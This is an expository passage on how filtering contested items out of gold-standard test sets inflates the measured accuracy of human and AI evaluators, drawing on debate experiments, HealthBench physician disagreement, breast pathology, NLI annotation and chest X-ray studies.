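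Language models can also do the filtering. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a test of reward models for AI agents, language models scored each agent's record of actions. Cases with widely differing scores, conflicting safety tags or ties got a second review, and the team discarded those that remained ambiguous. A separate model then compared the two records in each pair directly, and the team kept the pair only if that model confirmed the preference. The team deliberately included some near misses, with scores one point apart. But the filtering still removes cases that confuse the reviewing models, and a similar model may fail as a judge on exactly those cases.

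*AudioProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in reasoning about sound recordings. When two models had minor disagreements about a case, two human annotators labelled it. A third settled any split, and the team discarded the case if all three differed.

A filtered test set can still contain contested items. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) verified 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, then had people judge 5% of them again without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement was only around 80%. That check covered fewer than 70 pairs, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that a new panel would disagree with a fair number of the final gold labels.

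### Question selection in debate experiments

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters argue for different answers, and a less informed judge decides between them. Experiments on debate test the judge as an evaluator by measuring how often it picks the right answer. Several of the best-known experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test that had passed through a consensus filter before the debate researchers added their own.

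For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to compose multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Three or five annotators then read each full text, answered the questions without a time limit, and judged whether each question was answerable and unambiguous. The team kept a question if one answer had more than half the votes, counting the writer's, and if most annotators considered the question answerable and unambiguous. This removed 883 of the 7,620 questions (11.6%), leaving 6,737.

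Under this rule, a question could stay even if two of five readers called it ambiguous. Recorded agreement may also be too high, because annotators earned a 50-cent bonus for each question on which both their answer and their judgment of its clarity matched the majority. The bonus encourages careful reading, but it also rewards guessing what other people will say.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, selected much more strictly. They used only questions about science fiction stories, and each question had to meet five conditions:

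1. Every annotator with unlimited time chose the correct answer.
2. Fewer than half of the annotators who had only 45 seconds with the story did so.
3. Every annotator with unlimited time called the question answerable and unambiguous.
4. Those annotators gave an average rating of at least 1.5 for how much of the story a reader needs.
5. The writer's own answer matched the majority's.

They then cut the four possible answers down to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. They wanted questions that were hard to answer quickly but had a clear answer, and they wanted to avoid debates on "unresolvable topics". Consensus also shaped the panel of human judges, since they chose 21 of 30 candidates partly by how well the candidates agreed with each other.

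Human judges in this experiment were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a similar rule a few months earlier in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with human debaters. They took hard questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and reported results only for questions that required more than a sentence or two of the story to answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

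"Every annotator" meant three people for 59% of those questions and five for the rest. If 80% of careful readers would choose the accepted answer to a question, three readers would all choose it 51% of the time and five readers 33% of the time, so a few mildly contested questions probably passed the filter.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) needed no panel in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* because they used 976 programming problems, where automated tests decide whether a solution is correct, and 120 visual logic puzzles with exact answers. One model proposed a solution, another could agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model combinations they tried, compared with hearing only from the proposer. They call the extension of this result to "fuzzier" domains, where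 no program can check the answer, a hypothesis for further work.

These experiments provide good evidence that a judge who lacks information can learn from a debate, but almost none about contested questions. The QuALITY judges find the questions difficult because they haven't read the stories, while people who have read the stories agree on the answers. If careful readers disagreed, both debaters might have strong quotations. The debate could then help the judge see that the question is open, or the judge could simply side with the better arguer. We can't infer which is more likely from the 88% accuracy measured on clear questions.

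There are some signs of trouble even in the filtered set. When Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that 14% involved a correct answer that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. In 26%, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. (One debate could have several causes of error.)

Researchers could fairly easily test judges, at least AI judges, on the contested questions. QuALITY's public data include the share of annotators who called each question answerable, so researchers could run the same debates on questions that stayed in QuALITY but failed the stricter selection. They would then have to decide what counts as a correct judgement when readers disagree.

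### A study that kept every disagreement

Customer service is closer than reading comprehension to the work that companies want evaluators to do. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a customer and can change airline bookings or shop orders. Im and a product manager from the same organisation independently labelled 120 of them. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the company's policy, and whether it was right to change the customer's data or leave it alone.

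The two annotators disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations. They disagreed most about policy compliance, although both had the policy document, and their first answers to that question matched in 65% of cases. They then met and agreed to judge compliance by how the conversation ended, even if the agent had corrected a misstep along the way. When they separately labelled the policy question again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31 because both now answered "compliant" more often.

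Im dropped none of the 62 conversations on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators reviewed the evidence together and wrote down a reason for each final label. Requiring unanimity on all three questions would have left 58 of the 120 conversations. Filtering each question separately would have removed less data, because the annotators differed on 80 of the 360 labels (22%).

Policy compliance was also the question on which the automated evaluators did worst. None of the four, including an AI judge given the policy, did better than always labelling a conversation "compliant", which would match an estimated 69% of final labels across all 2,160 conversations. A test limited to agreed items would have contained fewer of these policy judgements, so readers would have learned less about a task that a deployed judge must perform.

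Adjudication has its own weakness, because the final labels depend on two colleagues, one of whom designed the study. But Im also published the labels from before adjudication, so anyone who distrusts the result can remove the 62 conversations and score the evaluators again.

Other recent teams have kept disputed cases with less effort. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which tests whether evaluators can spot bad working habits in coding agents, sent split cases to a third reviewer. These made up between 10% and 17% of cases, depending on the defect, and annotators agreed more readily on a repeated step than on faults in the agent's overall way of working. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can detect dangerous actions by household robots, relabelled 238 videos on which annotators differed too much.

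The share of contested items also depends on how well the builder explains the task. In a pilot for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on images and text, some annotators asked about details such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the team improved the instructions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

### Contested cases in realistic work

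Im chose the sample in the customer service study partly by how the automated evaluators had disagreed, so it may contain more difficult conversations than a random sample would. The figure of 62 out of 120 is therefore not an estimate for all conversations. Other studies get closer to everyday material by collecting requests from real users.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 pairs of AI responses, mostly to questions from real chatbot users. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators rated each AI reply in a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the replies.

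The second figure comes from a larger panel using a rating scale, which helps explain why it looks so much worse than the first. If each annotator independently gives the most common rating 76% of the time, five annotators will all give it in only 25% of cases. Three quarters of the cases an evaluator sees could therefore be "contested" even though most individual ratings match the most common one.

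For content safety, the evidence comes from annotators whose work is similar to a moderator's. Twelve people labelled conversations as safe or unsafe for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training the classifiers that screen AI conversations. Each conversation received at least three labels, and agreement was about 74%. If this is the share of conversations on which all the annotators agreed, 26% were contested. If it is the average agreement between pairs of annotators, and each conversation had three labels, about 39% were contested, because one of the three pairs still agrees when the labels split two to one.

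Specialists also disagree at substantial rates. Split and tied items made up 32% of the items retained in *AURA-Eval*. Physicians reportedly disagreed at a rate of 22.5% on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and He and colleagues found contested items in all three of the software-engineering benchmarks they studied.

These shares are mostly higher than the drop rates in published gold sets, but much of the difference comes from definitions. The figures for realistic material usually count every item on which the panel disagreed, while many filters remove an item only if there is no majority, so they keep most of the disagreements. A builder would have to apply the same panel size and the same rule to both the gold set and the real work to find out how far their case mixes differ.

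Disagreement among annotators might also differ from what working evaluators encounter. Professional moderators share detailed rules and learn from earlier rulings, which should reduce disagreement. Dataset builders also often choose examples for variety or difficulty, while a platform's ordinary traffic probably contains a much larger share of posts that nobody would dispute. The contested share of all traffic could therefore be well below 39%.

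### What escalation does to the case mix

Organisations usually let software decide the obvious cases and send only the rest to human reviewers. Tarleton Gillespie, a scholar of content moderation, recommended "leaving the less obvious or more controversial identifications to human reviewers". If this sorting works, contested cases will make up a larger share of what reviewers see than of all cases.

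The size of the change depends on how much likelier the system is to escalate a contested case than a clear one:

odds in the queue = odds in the stream × (escalation rate for contested cases ÷ escalation rate for clear cases)

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reported posts, of which 1,000 are contested. Its software escalates 60% of the contested posts and 5% of the clear ones. The escalation queue contains 600 contested posts and 450 clear ones, so the contested share rises from 10% to 57%. An evaluator that is right on 90% of clear posts and 60% of contested ones would score 87% on the full stream but only 73% on the queue. On the 8,950 posts that the software does not escalate, it would score 89%.

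These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one gold set cannot validate evaluators at every position in a moderation system. A filtered test would slightly overstate the accuracy of an evaluator that handles routine posts, but it would overstate accuracy by 17 points for one that reviews escalated posts.

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, designed a system to escalate contested cases. Their model predicts whether a comment is toxic and, separately, how much annotators would disagree about it. A comment goes to a person when the predicted disagreement exceeds a threshold set by moderators. The system also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, since this can be high for comments that people find easy and low for comments that divide them.

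That distinction matters because many escalation rules depend only on the software's output. Röttger and colleagues tested four hate speech detectors on 133 harmless statements such as "No [group] deserves to die". At least four out of five annotators had agreed on each one. Three of the detectors got fewer than 13% of them right, and the fourth got 96%. A platform that escalated every post on which its detectors disagreed would regularly send its moderators such statements. The queue would then be harder for software but not much more contested among human experts.

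The same formula applies to appeals and second opinions. If users appeal mainly against decisions that seem arguable, the appeals queue will contain a larger share of contested cases than the stream. If they appeal against every removal, the share will hardly change. A second reviewer who checks a random sample for quality control sees the same mix as the stream, while one consulted only when a colleague has doubts sees a far larger share of contested cases.

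The direction of the effect is easy to predict when a system targets disagreement, but its size in real organisations is uncertain. Villate-Castillo and colleagues found very little research on moderation systems in which people and software share the work. They discuss two earlier studies, only one of which concerned human oversight. None of the disagreement rates above comes from a live moderation queue or an appeals process, so they can't serve as the escalation rates in the formula.

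A platform could measure the effect by drawing random samples from its full stream and its review queue, then having one panel label both without knowing which sample each item came from. The panel should be larger than usual. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators per item for subjective tasks, while most of the gold sets described here used two to five.

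## Why experts disagree on the items that filters remove

Dropping a contested item improves a gold set if the panel split because somebody misread the question, but makes the set less realistic if they split because the case is hard to judge. A two-to-one vote can result from either, so a builder has to find out why the raters disagreed before deciding whether a filter is improving the test or distorting it.

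### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true once and false another time. Tiredness or distraction explains the second label, and the annotator would probably correct it after looking again.

Raters also disagree when an item lacks information they need, because they fill the gap in different ways. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, asked six dermatologists to diagnose 270 images of skin lesions. The team's neural networks had all misclassified 190 of these images and had all classified the other 80 correctly. The dermatologists agreed less on the 190 misclassified images than on the other 80. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to larger panels,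 was 0.275 for the first group and 0.456 for the second. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or poor quality.

Even if all 18 poor-quality images were in the difficult group, they would make up less than 10% of it, although Cino and colleagues call image quality a primary driver of the errors. Where the team could trace the source of a difficult image's label, a tissue examination had nearly always confirmed the label. A filter that dropped such images would remove questions with known answers that both people and machines tend to get wrong.

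Careful raters who have all the information can still disagree when the criteria are vague. Levine and Zeldes (2025), in *Subjectivity in the Annotation of Bridging Anaphora*, had pairs of linguists mark phrases that a reader understands through something mentioned earlier, such as "the door" after "a house". The annotators had to judge whether the thing a phrase referred to was "to some degree accessible", and to decide for themselves what degree was enough. The second annotator found only 34% of the phrases that the first had marked. When both marked the same phrase, they linked it to the same earlier mention 72% of the time.

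Finally, people can fully understand a question and still answer it differently. In another of Chew and colleagues' examples, one annotator always labels the sentence "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another always labels it inoffensive. More information or closer attention would not make them agree. A stricter definition of "offensive" might, but whoever wrote it would have to choose between the two annotators' views.

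### Telling the causes apart

A builder can ask raters to label the same item again some weeks later, to write down their reasons, or to check each other's reasons. Each cause should produce a different pattern:

| Cause | Same rater, second time | Written reason | Other raters' view of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | often changes the label | does not support the label | they reject it, and so does its writer |
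| Missing information | may guess differently | contains an assumption | plausible if the assumption holds |
| Vague criterion | usually keeps the label | interprets the rule in one of several ways | depends on how they interpret the rule |
| Lasting difference of judgment | keeps the label | weighs the same facts differently | reasonable, though they disagree |

Asking the same raters to label items again can expose careless mistakes. But this alone can't show whether raters disagree because a criterion is vague or because their judgments consistently differ, since a rater may interpret a vague criterion the same way every time.

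In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements by whether one statement follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, a task called natural language inference. They wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 labels with reasons. Two months later, they judged whether each reason plausibly supported its label. They judged their own reasons too, as *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes. If annotators reject their own earlier reason, the label was probably a mistake. If they stand by it, and colleagues who chose another label find it plausible, the item probably has more than one defensible answer.

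Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgments. In their models, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, and a typical judge accepted about 90% of the reasons. The odds that annotators would reject their own label were 32% lower on ambiguous items than on others. This is hard to explain if the labels on ambiguous items were mostly slips, although Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items partly from the annotations.

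Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes more from lasting differences between annotators than from difficulties with particular items. Their figures support this only in part. In the model of whether a judge accepts a reason, the variance was 1.16 for judges' strictness, 0.94 for items, and 0.23 for the pairing of a particular writer with a particular judge. They had expected pairings to matter much more than items if each annotator had their own consistent view of the truth, but pairings mattered much less. The estimate for strictness also rests on only four people. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators who share a bad shortcut would agree with each other as consistently as those who share a defensible interpretation.

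Reasons are expensive to collect. *EVADE* (2025) therefore uses language models to write and check explanations in order to find label errors.

### What divides physicians in HealthBench

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to find the sources of disagreement in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. A physician reads a conversation, an AI response and one criterion, then marks whether the response meets the criterion. In the data, 186 physicians made 60,896 of these judgments on 29,511 cases (a case is one response paired with one criterion). They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

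Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variance of the labels with the model

label = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect measures how lenient a physician is in general, and the criterion effect measures how often responses meet a particular criterion.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
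| Residual, at case level | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in leniency explain very little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so excluding a few bad raters would not have solved the problem.

The 81.8% residual includes both unexplained disagreement between physicians and differences between cases they agree about, such as one response clearly meeting a criterion and another clearly failing it, because the model has no separate term for the case. A rough calculation separates the two. If two physicians disagree about a case 22% of the time, the average variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11. Subtracting the small physician effect leaves about 0.106 for unexplained disagreement, which is a little over 70% of the residual. The rest is variation between cases.

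Disagreement was hard to predict. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the measure. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference. Physicians disagreed more on criteria that called for a value judgment, but a model that included this factor explained only about 1% of the variation. Predictions based on numerical representations of the text did no better than chance.

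The clearest lead came from tags that physicians had assigned to the conversations in a separate consensus process. These were available for 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

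Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. One possible reason is that the physicians were grading responses, so they could agree that a response handled an open medical question well without having to settle the question. Across the full data, physicians disagreed least on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%) and most on criteria about asking for more context (30.0%).

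Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The effect looks larger in counts. Physicians disagreed on about 1,640 of the tagged cases, and they would have disagreed on about 500 (31%) fewer if cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing had divided them only as often as cases with no uncertainty. This estimate assumes that the missing context or ambiguous phrasing caused the extra disagreement, but these conversations may differ in other ways too.

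The main limit is the number of raters, since 94.1% of cases had exactly two. A one-to-one tie could mean that one physician was careless or that the whole profession is divided. Since no physician judged the same case twice, the residual mixes lasting differences of judgment with random error. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that random error could account for 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this on a study of pathologists.

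### The case that disagreement is real

Some researchers argue that much disagreement is not a defect. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty disputed seven "myths" of human annotation, including that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. They argued that disagreement can reveal ambiguous content, incomplete guidelines and differences between annotators. According to *EVADE*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that disagreements in natural language inference are often systematic and not just noise. Using a larger panel tends to cancel out random errors but not systematic differences.

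*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, builds on this work and presents two versions of a position it calls perspectivism. Weak perspectivism collects many opinions on each item but may still reduce them to one label. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels throughout training and testing, and several scoring methods follow this approach. Consensus filtering that removes items because opinions differ is incompatible with both versions.

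Cabitza and colleagues apply the argument to medicine as well as to matters of taste. In one study they cite, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority label on more than 89% of the images. They also point out that on very complex cases most raters may be wrong and the real experts may be in the minority. That would be a reason to keep a disputed item even if it has only one correct answer.

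Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs more raters and makes validation harder, because no single answer serves as the standard. They also list separating subjective judgment from error as an open problem. This is a serious gap for anyone building a gold set, because treating every minority label as a valid perspective preserves careless mistakes along with considered opinions.

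The best-known medical evidence shows why the two are hard to separate. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, compared the diagnoses of 115 practising US pathologists with those of a panel of three experts. Each pathologist examined 60 of 240 biopsies, one slide per biopsy. The panel members first made their own diagnoses and then settled their differences in discussion. Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel's final diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but agreement depended heavily on the type of case:

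| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Panel members' own first diagnoses agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (a preinvasive stage) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

Atypia lies between clearly benign tissue and cancer. Elmore and colleagues explain that the features of breast tissue form a continuum and that the diagnostic categories impose boundaries on it. We'd expect even competent pathologists to disagree near a boundary. Panel members' first diagnoses differed from the final diagnosis 70 times, and 43 of those differences concerned atypia, although atypia made up only 30% of the biopsies. A unanimity filter would therefore have removed cases mainly from the category that practising pathologists found hardest.

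Adjudication didn't settle every case convincingly. The panel was unanimous at first on 180 of the 240 biopsies. On 17 of the other 60, its final diagnosis differed from the participating pathologists' most common diagnosis.

Much of the disagreement about atypia may come from borderline slides that the same pathologist reads differently on different days, rather than from lasting, opposed views among pathologists. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists examined the same biopsies again months later. They repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of cases of invasive cancer and 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, but only 53% of cases of atypia. A second reading reveals this inconsistency but doesn't make the slide less ambiguous.

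The design of the breast study probably increased disagreement too. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included a large share of atypia, so 75.3% is not an estimate of agreement in everyday practice. They gave participants no standard definitions and only a single slide per case, which contains less information than a pathologist may have at work. Discussion can help show which of these factors matters. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists from the UK and Ireland reviewed ten biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree, then discussed them in two online meetings and examined the cell features in each.

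### The case that disputed items are faulty

Other evidence supports the builders who distrust disputed items. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions in nine widely used tests of AI models. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than models that do poorly. They flagged questions that broke this pattern, and experts confirmed evident flaws, including ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and faulty grading, in up to 84% of them.

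This method flags questions that strong models get wrong and weak models get right. These are more suspicious than questions that only strong models get right, which may just be hard. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, the method found faulty questions better than two simpler measures of how much the models' results varied.

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual check of Omni-MATH, in which a mathematician read all 4,428 olympiad-level problems twice. The revised set, Omni-MATH-2, contains edits to 647 problems (14.6%) and marks 247 (5.6%) as non-standard, for example because they ask for a proof or depend on an image. Some edits only corrected formatting, so the 14.6% includes problems that could already be solved.

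The team then had two AI judges grade five models' answers to the 4,181 clean problems. One judge was Omni-Judge, which came with the original test, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. In 14, they found another fault in the test, usually a wrong or incomplete reference answer. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, most often because it failed to recognize that two mathematical expressions were equal.

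A split between raters can therefore come almost entirely from one incompetent rater. But this result doesn't transfer easily to panels of experts, because Olympiad answers are usually right or wrong and one of these judges was much weaker than the other. The physicians in HealthBench differed little in general leniency, which doesn't show that they were equally competent. Neither Ballon and colleagues nor Truong and colleagues measured what share of the items human experts disagree on are faulty.

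The results show that disputed items are a good place to look for faults, even after careful cleaning. But a builder who only deletes those items never learns what was wrong. Removing the 338 disputed answers from a test of AI judges would have hidden most of the evidence that Omni-Judge was unreliable.

An agreement filter can also leave faulty items in place. Omni-MATH contained 61 problems that had an image in the original contest. On 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve the problem, and the team confirmed that the information was missing from the text. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies as incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 as incorrect. A filter based on agreement between these two judges would have kept 27 of the cases with the wrong label.

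### Repairing an item or dropping it

Dropping an item is quick, but it treats a fault that a builder could fix as inherent to the case. The Omni-MATH-2 team restored missing information where they could find it and tagged the problems that remained unsuitable for the usual grading. Only 25 of the 4,428 problems (0.6%) were defective enough to be tagged "should delete". One of these asked for the smallest positive integer that appeared in no problem at a particular contest, which nobody could work out without the contest papers.

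Some problems are sound but need a different grading method. The 115 problems that asked for a proof had reference answers such as "Proven", and a judge that only compares final answers can't assess a proof. Another 54 asked for an estimate. On one, GPT-5 gave an estimate that would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules, but Omni-Judge marked it incorrect because it differed from the exact figure. Dropping these problems reduces errors in the automatic score, but it also removes proof and estimation from the test.

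When an item is missing information, the right remedy depends on what information the evaluator will have in use. If someone lost a figure while copying a problem into a dataset, restoring it makes the test more realistic. If a patient's question omits their age, adding it may make the test less realistic, because real patients leave things out. It may be better to keep the question as it is and clarify the criterion, for example by stating that a good response must ask for the age. Dropping the question removes a chance to test whether an evaluator recognises when a response should ask for more information.

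Clearer criteria don't always bring agreement. Even after *Multimodal RewardBench* improved its instructions, a quarter of the verdicts on correctness were not unanimous. The builder also needs new labels after changing a criterion, because raters gave the old labels under the old criterion. Chew and colleagues recommend spending money on clearer items and instructions when difficult items cause most of the disagreement, and on repeat labels and information about the raters when lasting differences between raters cause most of it.

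A builder with thousands of items may be able to investigate only a sample of the splits, but even a sample can show what a filter would discard. In *HATEMOJI*, for example, interviews with the annotators led the researchers to keep more than half of the disputed or flagged cases. If a similar check showed that most splits were slips or copying errors, dropping the unexamined ones would do little harm. But if most were borderline cases like the atypia slides, dropping them would remove the part of the job that experts find hardest.

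## The same evaluators scored on agreed and on contested items

The most direct way to measure inflation is to keep the contested items and calculate one evaluator's accuracy at each level of agreement. Several studies have published such figures. Some test AI systems that diagnose patients or classify posts rather than grade someone else's work, but they also score those systems against a panel's answers.

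### Judging whether one sentence follows from another

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, published an influential early breakdown of scores by annotator agreement. They built ChaosNLI, a dataset of 4,645 questions, each labelled by 100 people. About two thirds of the questions came from SNLI and MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs for natural language inference, each already labelled by five annotators. Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five had chosen the majority label.

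They then sorted the questions by the entropy of the new labels, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer i. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the answers split evenly. The language models of the time matched the majority label on about 90% of the questions with the most agreement and about 50% of those with the least. On the questions with the least agreement, some models did worse than a baseline that ignored the question.

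The larger panel also agreed strongly on many pairs that had split the original annotators three to two. In the first sentence of one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and in the second she is listening to music. The original annotators voted three to two that the first sentence implied the second, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that it did not. A unanimity filter on the original votes would have removed this pair as contested despite this agreement.

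In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan and colleagues rescored an AI judge in the same way. They had Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, label almost 10,000 MNLI pairs, a task similar to checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. They sampled 20 answers for each pair and used the most common. The judge matched the five annotators' majority label on 82% of all pairs. It matched on 89% of pairs when all five annotators agreed, 78% when four did, and 61% when fewer did. Keeping only the unanimous pairs would have left 58% of the set and raised the judge's measured accuracy by 7 points.

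The results were almost identical on a second part of MNLI. On SNLI, the judge scored 76% overall, 80% on unanimous pairs and 61% on the most contested.

Weaker judges gained less from filtering. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, the later paper by Elangovan and colleagues, gives the same breakdown for four models. The weakest, a Mistral model, matched 59% of the unanimous SNLI labels, 62% of those backed by four annotators and 54% of the most contested. Its accuracy on the whole collection works out at 59%, so filtering for unanimity would not have raised its score.

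### How a random labeller can look competent

On the most contested MNLI pairs, Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to do better than people. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04 among the annotators and 0.37 between the judge's answers and the majority labels. On unanimous pairs, the annotators' alpha was 1.00 by construction and the judge's was 0.83. Across the whole collection, the annotators' alpha was 0.70 and the judge's was 0.72, so a reader could easily conclude that the judge was as reliable as a person.

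The comparison is uneven because the judge has to match a majority label, while the annotators have to match each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that comparing models with the human majority vote instead of with individual people raised alpha by 0.08 on average.

Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller that answers at random and compared it with two simulated humans. The random labeller looked better as the share of contested items grew, because on yes/no questions it matches each human half of the time, however often the humans agree with each other. If the humans split on 60% of the items, they match each other on only 40%, so the random labeller appears to agree with people more than people agree with each other. If they split on 10%, they match each other on 90%, and the random labeller clearly does worse.

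This weakness can affect formal validation too. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, allows the judge a larger margin when humans disagree more. A random judge sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above that level. *AltRA-Test* recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. These results support the builders who distrust contested items, since a random evaluator can pass on an unfiltered set with very low agreement.

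### X-rays, mammograms and skin conditions

The chest X-ray study by Elangovan and colleagues has an important advantage over the inference studies because it includes experts who did not help set the labels. Five radiologists had examined 500 X-rays for each of nine findings, such as an enlarged heart. Elangovan and colleagues compared the five radiologists' majority labels with the answers of three other radiologists and four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

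The three outside radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when all five panel members agreed, and 63% of the time when the panel split three to two. The coin-toss model predicts almost the same scores. The radiologists' accuracy on all images averaged about 86% over the nine findings, so a unanimity filter would have inflated a qualified radiologist's score by 9 points. Gemini 3 averaged 77% on all images, 85% on unanimous ones and 61% on the most contested.

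Lung opacity, a cloudy area on the image, gives the cleanest comparison between levels of agreement. Slightly over half of the images were positive at every level, so a change in how common the finding is can't explain the results:

| Lung opacity | All five agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside radiologists | 96% | 83% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 | 89% | 82% | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 79% | 58% |

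For an enlarged heart, whether the panel agreed is hard to separate from whether the finding was present. Only 3.7% of the unanimous images were positive, compared with 51% of those that split the panel three to two. Keeping only the unanimous images would have raised Gemini 3's accuracy from 75% to 91%, but an evaluator that always answered "no" would have scored 96% on them. It would also have lowered Gemini 3's F1 from 0.66 to 0.35, largely because F1 falls when positive cases are rare.

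On some findings, the models scored barely higher when the experts agreed. Gemini 3's accuracy in detecting a widened mediastinum, the central part of the chest, was 56% on the most contested images and 60% on the unanimous ones. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 both had an F1 of about 0.75 when the experts split three to two and 0.76 when they all agreed. Their accuracy was 72% both on unanimous images and overall, while the outside radiologists scored 98% on unanimous images and 93% overall. Filtering would therefore have raised the radiologists' scores but barely changed the models', because the models mainly missed or misread things that every expert could see.

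The same paper rescored an AI system on about 200,000 mammogram results. Two doctors had read each mammogram, and a third opinion settled any disagreement. The published differences imply that the AI's accuracy was about 58% when the two doctors agreed, 42% when they disagreed, and 56% overall. The doctors disagreed on only about a tenth of the cases, so dropping these would have raised the AI's overall accuracy by just 2 points.

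Disagreement was much more common in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024). The paper's AI model chose among 419 skin conditions, using photographs and a medical history. A panel of three dermatologists supplied the accepted diagnosis for each case, and the AI counted as right if that diagnosis was among its top three. The study separately scored the original diagnoses made by Stanford dermatologists.

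| Panel's first choices | AI, photos taken in clinics | Stanford dermatologists, same photos | AI, photos taken by patients | Stanford dermatologists, same photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% | 72% | 95% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

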